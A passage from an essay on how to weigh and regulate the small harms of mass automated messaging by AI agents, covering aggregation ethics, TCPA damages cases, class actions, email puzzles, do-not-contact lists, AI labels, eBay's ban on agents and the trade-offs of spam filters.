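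People who disagree about aggregation will also disagree about how much may be done to stop small harms, because stopping someone may harm her seriously. Someone who adds up all harms, as Norcross does, has to count the thousand pains an Inflictor causes as heavily as those a Traditional Torturer causes, and might have to allow killing the Inflictor if she had enough victims. Limited aggregation, which sets aside claims much smaller than the largest one, avoids this conclusion, but it would also protect an Inflictor with a billion victims from being killed.

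But McMahan's limit for the Inflictor seems too low when the harm is lost time or money. If an operator deliberately wastes 20 seconds of a thousand people's time, each loses about 8.3 cents' worth. A fine equivalent to a hundred of the Inflictor's pains would be $8.33, which hardly anyone would call excessive for stopping a mailing that wastes $83 worth of its readers' time. This is probably because a hundred pains at once are much worse than the same pains one at a time, whereas a fine of $8.33 is not much worse than a hundred fines of 8.3 cents. So the Inflictor is a good reason not to do anything terrible to a mass sender, but a weak reason against modest fines that rise with the number of recipients.

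McMahan is writing about defence, which he distinguishes from punishment. What a person deserves depends only on what they have done, but what we may do to them in defence also depends on who else will suffer if we don't and what other options we have. Suppose a thousand accounts are flooding somebody's inbox, and the email provider can stop this only by suspending all of them for a day. The suspension could be fair even to an operator whose agent sent a single message. It wouldn't show that this operator deserves a fine afterwards, and any fine shouldn't be larger because the provider had to suspend 999 others.

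Defence also has to be necessary, and McMahan interprets this more strictly than most. On his view, if a sharp pinch would prevent 999 of a torturer's thousand shocks, we may not kill the torturer to prevent the last one, and the victim has to bear it. Similarly, if a cap would stop 999 of every thousand unwanted messages, it would be hard to justify closing people's accounts to stop the last one.

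### Five hundred dollars a call

American law can be much harsher. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated calls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress’s Statutory Damages Authority* (2022), recipients can sue for their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, for each illegal call. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, adds that the amount can rise to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

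Damages for 100,000 calls come to $50 million, or $150 million if the violations were wilful. If each call wasted 20 seconds, the recipients together lost time worth about $8,300, and $50 million is about 6,000 times that. A ringing phone is more disturbing than an email, but even if each call did $5 worth of harm, $50 million would be 100 times the amount needed to compensate the recipients.

A jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, and the trial court ordered it to pay $925 million, or $500 per call. In 2022 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, set the award aside, holding that a total can be so disproportionate that it violates the Constitution even if the amount per call is fair. The Congressional Research Service notes that other appeals courts have suggested that only the amount per call matters.

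The problem of aggregation arises again on the sender's side. Each recipient has their own claim to $500, so even Taurek could accept the award without adding up anyone's losses. But someone who thinks that a total spread over a million people has no importance of its own can still object to the $925 million, because a single company has to pay all of it.

In February 2024, the trial court put off the constitutional question and ordered that the recipients first be invited to claim. It said that if no more than 15% did so, the award would probably raise no concern. Klotz complains that the court never explained why 15%, or $139 million, would be acceptable.

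### Suing for everybody at once

Hardly any recipient would go to court over 20 lost seconds, and even $500 may not be worth the trouble. A *class action* partly solves this problem by letting a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which gives lawyers a reason to take the case.

A class action doesn't get money to most of the people who received the calls. Fox Rothschild's *A Decade of Litigation* (2026) describes a case against the company Comodo over recorded sales calls. Of 12,757 identified class members, 1,266 made valid claims. They received about $755,000 in total, an average of $596.17 each, with more going to those who had received more calls. About nine in ten class members got nothing, yet the court considered the response unusually good.

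Settlements also tend to be far smaller than the law's maximum. The web company GoDaddy agreed to a $35 million fund for about 1.26 million people it had called or texted. Each could choose $35 in cash or a $150 voucher. At $500 each, the group could have asked for at least $630 million. The trial court awarded their lawyers $7 million of the fund.

### Can one text be an injury?

Federal courts can hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a real injury. In *Salcedo v. Hanna* (2019), John Salcedo had received one text from his former lawyer, offering a discount on future services. LexBlog quotes the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on this: "Annoying, perhaps, but not a basis for invoking the jurisdiction of the federal courts." In *11th Circuit Holds That Single Unwanted Text Message Does Not Confer Standing*, Akin Gump welcomed the decision as a check on abusive lawsuits, since Salcedo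 was seeking damages for a whole class of people. Judge Jill Pryor agreed with the result but stressed that it applied only to a single text.

Four years later, the Eleventh Circuit changed its mind in *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), a class action involving GoDaddy. About 91,000 class members had received only one text, and all the judges who took part agreed that one text was enough to count as an injury.

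The court began with an older legal wrong called intrusion upon seclusion, which covers hounding somebody with phone calls. Two or three calls don't amount to hounding, and GoDaddy said that one text certainly didn't. But its lawyer admitted at the hearing that one text a day for thirty days would be offensive enough. The court called this admission "the whole ballgame". If thirty texts are enough, it asked, what about 29, or 28, or two? It reasoned that a single text does the same kind of harm as thirty, only less of it, and that Congress may decide how much harm is enough to sue over.

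This seems right, but it doesn't show that $500 is the right price for one text. A harm can be real enough for a court to consider and still be worth only a few cents. The judges were deciding who decides which harms are real enough, and they accepted that one text is a very small harm.

Even the line Congress drew is now disputed. A separate part of the Act lets people sue over sales calls that break the do-not-call rules if they have had "more than one telephone call" within 12 months. Kirkland & Ellis' *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Calls”* (2026) reports that in July 2026 another appeals court held that texts don't count as calls under this rule. Eichhorn and Desilme's *Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls" Under Section 227(c)(5)* (2026) points out that companies must still obey state laws and the Act's rules on automated dialling. The National Law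 Review notes that courts have applied those dialling rules to texts.

AI agents may escape the dialling rules for a different reason. The Act defines an automatic dialling system as equipment that can use "a random or sequential number generator" to store or produce phone numbers and then dial them. An agent that reads about someone's work, finds their number and sends them a text probably doesn't use such a generator. If the agent phoned them in an artificial voice, another part of the rule would apply. The Act doesn't cover emails like the ones from iLands.

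### Paying for the senders who got away

Klotz objects that the prospect of huge damages pushes companies to settle even when they broke the law by accident and did hardly any harm. The usual reply is that damages have to deter as well as compensate. Most senders never pay anything, so breaking the law would still be profitable if the few who do pay had to cover only the harm they caused.

This reply is partly right, but its strength depends on how likely illegal senders are to face a class action. Suppose a call does 8.3 cents' worth of harm, and a tenth of recipients claim when there is a class action, as in the Comodo case. If every illegal sender faced a class action, damages of 83 cents a call would make senders pay for the harm on average. If only one sender in 100 did, the amount would have to be $83. Damages of $500 would be about right if one sender in 600 faced a class action. That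 rate may be realistic for senders who use false names, but surely not for a company that calls its own customers.

The sender who is caught is then punished for the other 599 as well, which is hard to justify as what that sender deserves. But McMahan discusses a case that might support it, in which killing one Harmless Torturer would also stop 99 others from pressing their buttons. He thinks the killing would be permissible, because the man is culpably taking part in something terrible and his death would greatly relieve a thousand victims. By the same reasoning, a heavy penalty for one person who joined in a flood of vicious abuse might be fair if it deterred the rest. Such a penalty is harder to defend for an Inflictor, since stopping even a hundred Inflictors would spare no one more than a trivial pain.

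Some laws limit the total a defendant has to pay. The Congressional Research Service cites the Truth in Lending Act, under which a company that loses a class action pays at most $1 million or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less. This would be a bad rule for automated messages. At $500 a call, somebody worth $50,000 would reach the limit after one call and a large company after 2,000, and neither would owe anything more for further calls.

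It would be better to lower the amount owed for each message as the number of messages rises, but never to zero. A court could also consider how often and how deliberately the sender broke the rules, as American debt collection law already requires.

### Charging for each message

Preventing the messages would avoid most of these difficulties. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for every email. If each puzzle took ten seconds, someone who sent a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a bulk sender could send at most 8,640 a day from one computer.

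In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected to making computers solve a puzzle for each email they send, because spammers use other people's computers. With 10,000 hijacked machines, a spammer could still send 86 million emails a day, while a club with one computer would need more than 11 days to send its newsletter to 100,000 subscribers. They concluded that any puzzle hard enough to stop the spammers would also stop some honest senders.

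A payment in money could at least go to the reader. If a stranger had to pay you 8.3 cents to write to you, you would get back roughly what your 20 seconds were worth. An operator who can write a tailored email for a tenth of a cent could no longer stay in business while taking $83 worth of readers' time for each dollar of sales. The readers' loss would fall to just under a dollar, even before counting the payments to them. The retired engineer would pay $4.15 to send her 50 letters.

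A price has its own problems. Eight cents is worth much more in some countries than in others, and a spammer who hijacks somebody's account spends the owner's money. A price also works badly for harms other than lost time. Someone could send a journalist a thousand insults for $83, and might be willing to pay that.

### Limits, lists and labels

A limit on how many strangers an operator may contact places no burden on most people. It has to apply to the operator, because a limit on each agent does very little. If each of the 77,508 agents on iLands in October could send 50 emails a day, together they could send almost 3.9 million a day. But a limit on operators works only if somebody can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. It also doesn't help somebody whom many different operators contact at once, as in Jeff Sebo's case.

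A list that agents from every company had to check before writing would help Sebo. People who never want to hear from agents could say so once. The list could also limit how many agents write to each person, say to three a week, which would have cut Sebo's 40 emails to three. Operators would pay for the checks, which should be cheap. The drawback for recipients is that the limit might block an email worth reading.

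A do-not-email list would not stop spammers who ignored it, and could help them, since it would contain many working email addresses. Its operator could keep the addresses secret and only confirm whether a given address was on the list, but a spammer might still use it to test guesses.

Another option is to require agents to identify themselves as AI. The two emails JayJay received did this, and he still had to read them, but his email program could have used the label to sort them into a separate folder. If most people deleted that folder unread, however, operators would have a strong reason to leave the label off, and the honest ones who kept it would lose their readers. The same thing happened with curl's form, where nobody ticked the box after the first few people had admitted using AI.

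So labels need a way to catch people who leave them off. An agent could carry a registration number that only the platform can match to a person, so its operator could stay anonymous to the recipient. Identification would also reduce the need for large penalties. If half of all illegal senders were caught, instead of one in 600, the damages needed to deter them would fall from $500 to less than $2 a call. But people who run agents on their own computers could leave the number off.

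### eBay shuts agents out

A company can also ban agents. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that eBay and many other online shops have recently banned other companies' shopping bots, and that some users are getting around the bans.

A ban is simple because the owner of a website doesn't have to decide which agents behave well. But it also stops people who were doing no harm, and the owner still has to recognise agents, which can go wrong. In early October Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay concluded that somebody had broken in, so it deleted the listings, reset his password and locked the account.

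Locking the account was a sensible response to what looked like a theft, and it presumably did Wennerberg no lasting harm. But somebody who sells on eBay for a living could lose far more from a locked account than anyone would lose from 20 hasty listings. Asking for confirmation before the listings went online would have worked equally well whether a thief or an agent had created them.

A ban on agents also makes more sense for a shop than for email. People who dislike eBay's rule can sell somewhere else, and those who prefer to deal with humans may welcome it. If every email provider banned agents, someone who needed an agent to write to strangers would have no alternative.

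### A million lost messages

Filters, limits and bans all make mistakes, and automation multiplies these mistakes along with the messages. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate messages will block a million out of every billion.

Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how much unwanted mail the filter blocks. Suppose the billion legitimate messages arrive with nine billion unwanted ones, and the filter catches 99% of those. For every legitimate message it loses, it blocks 8,910 unwanted ones and saves about 50 hours of reading, worth about $740 at $15 an hour. Few emails are worth that much, so this is a very good filter.

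Now suppose that a stricter setting would catch 99.5% of the unwanted messages but lose twice as many legitimate ones. The change would block 45 million more unwanted messages and lose a million more legitimate ones, so it would save 15 minutes, or $3.75, for each extra legitimate message lost. Many emails are worth more than that to the people who sent them or were waiting for them. The stricter setting is therefore probably a mistake, even though on average it would still save nearly 25 hours for each legitimate message lost.

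Averages also hide the worst losses. If one blocked message in a thousand was a job offer or a hospital appointment, a thousand people would miss something important under the first setting. Turning the filter off would also cause serious losses, because nine out of ten messages in everybody's inbox would be junk and people would overlook plenty of job offers among them. So even someone who refuses to weigh lost seconds against serious losses need not favor turning it off.

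It also matters whether the mistakes keep falling on the same people. A million lost messages could mean one each for a million senders, most of whom would just write again. It could also mean a hundred each for 10,000 senders, perhaps because the filter tends to block messages from a small email company or messages in the slightly stiff English of people who write with an AI's help. Those people would rarely get replies and might not know why. Telling senders that a message was blocked would let them phone instead, but it would also let spammers find out which wording gets through.
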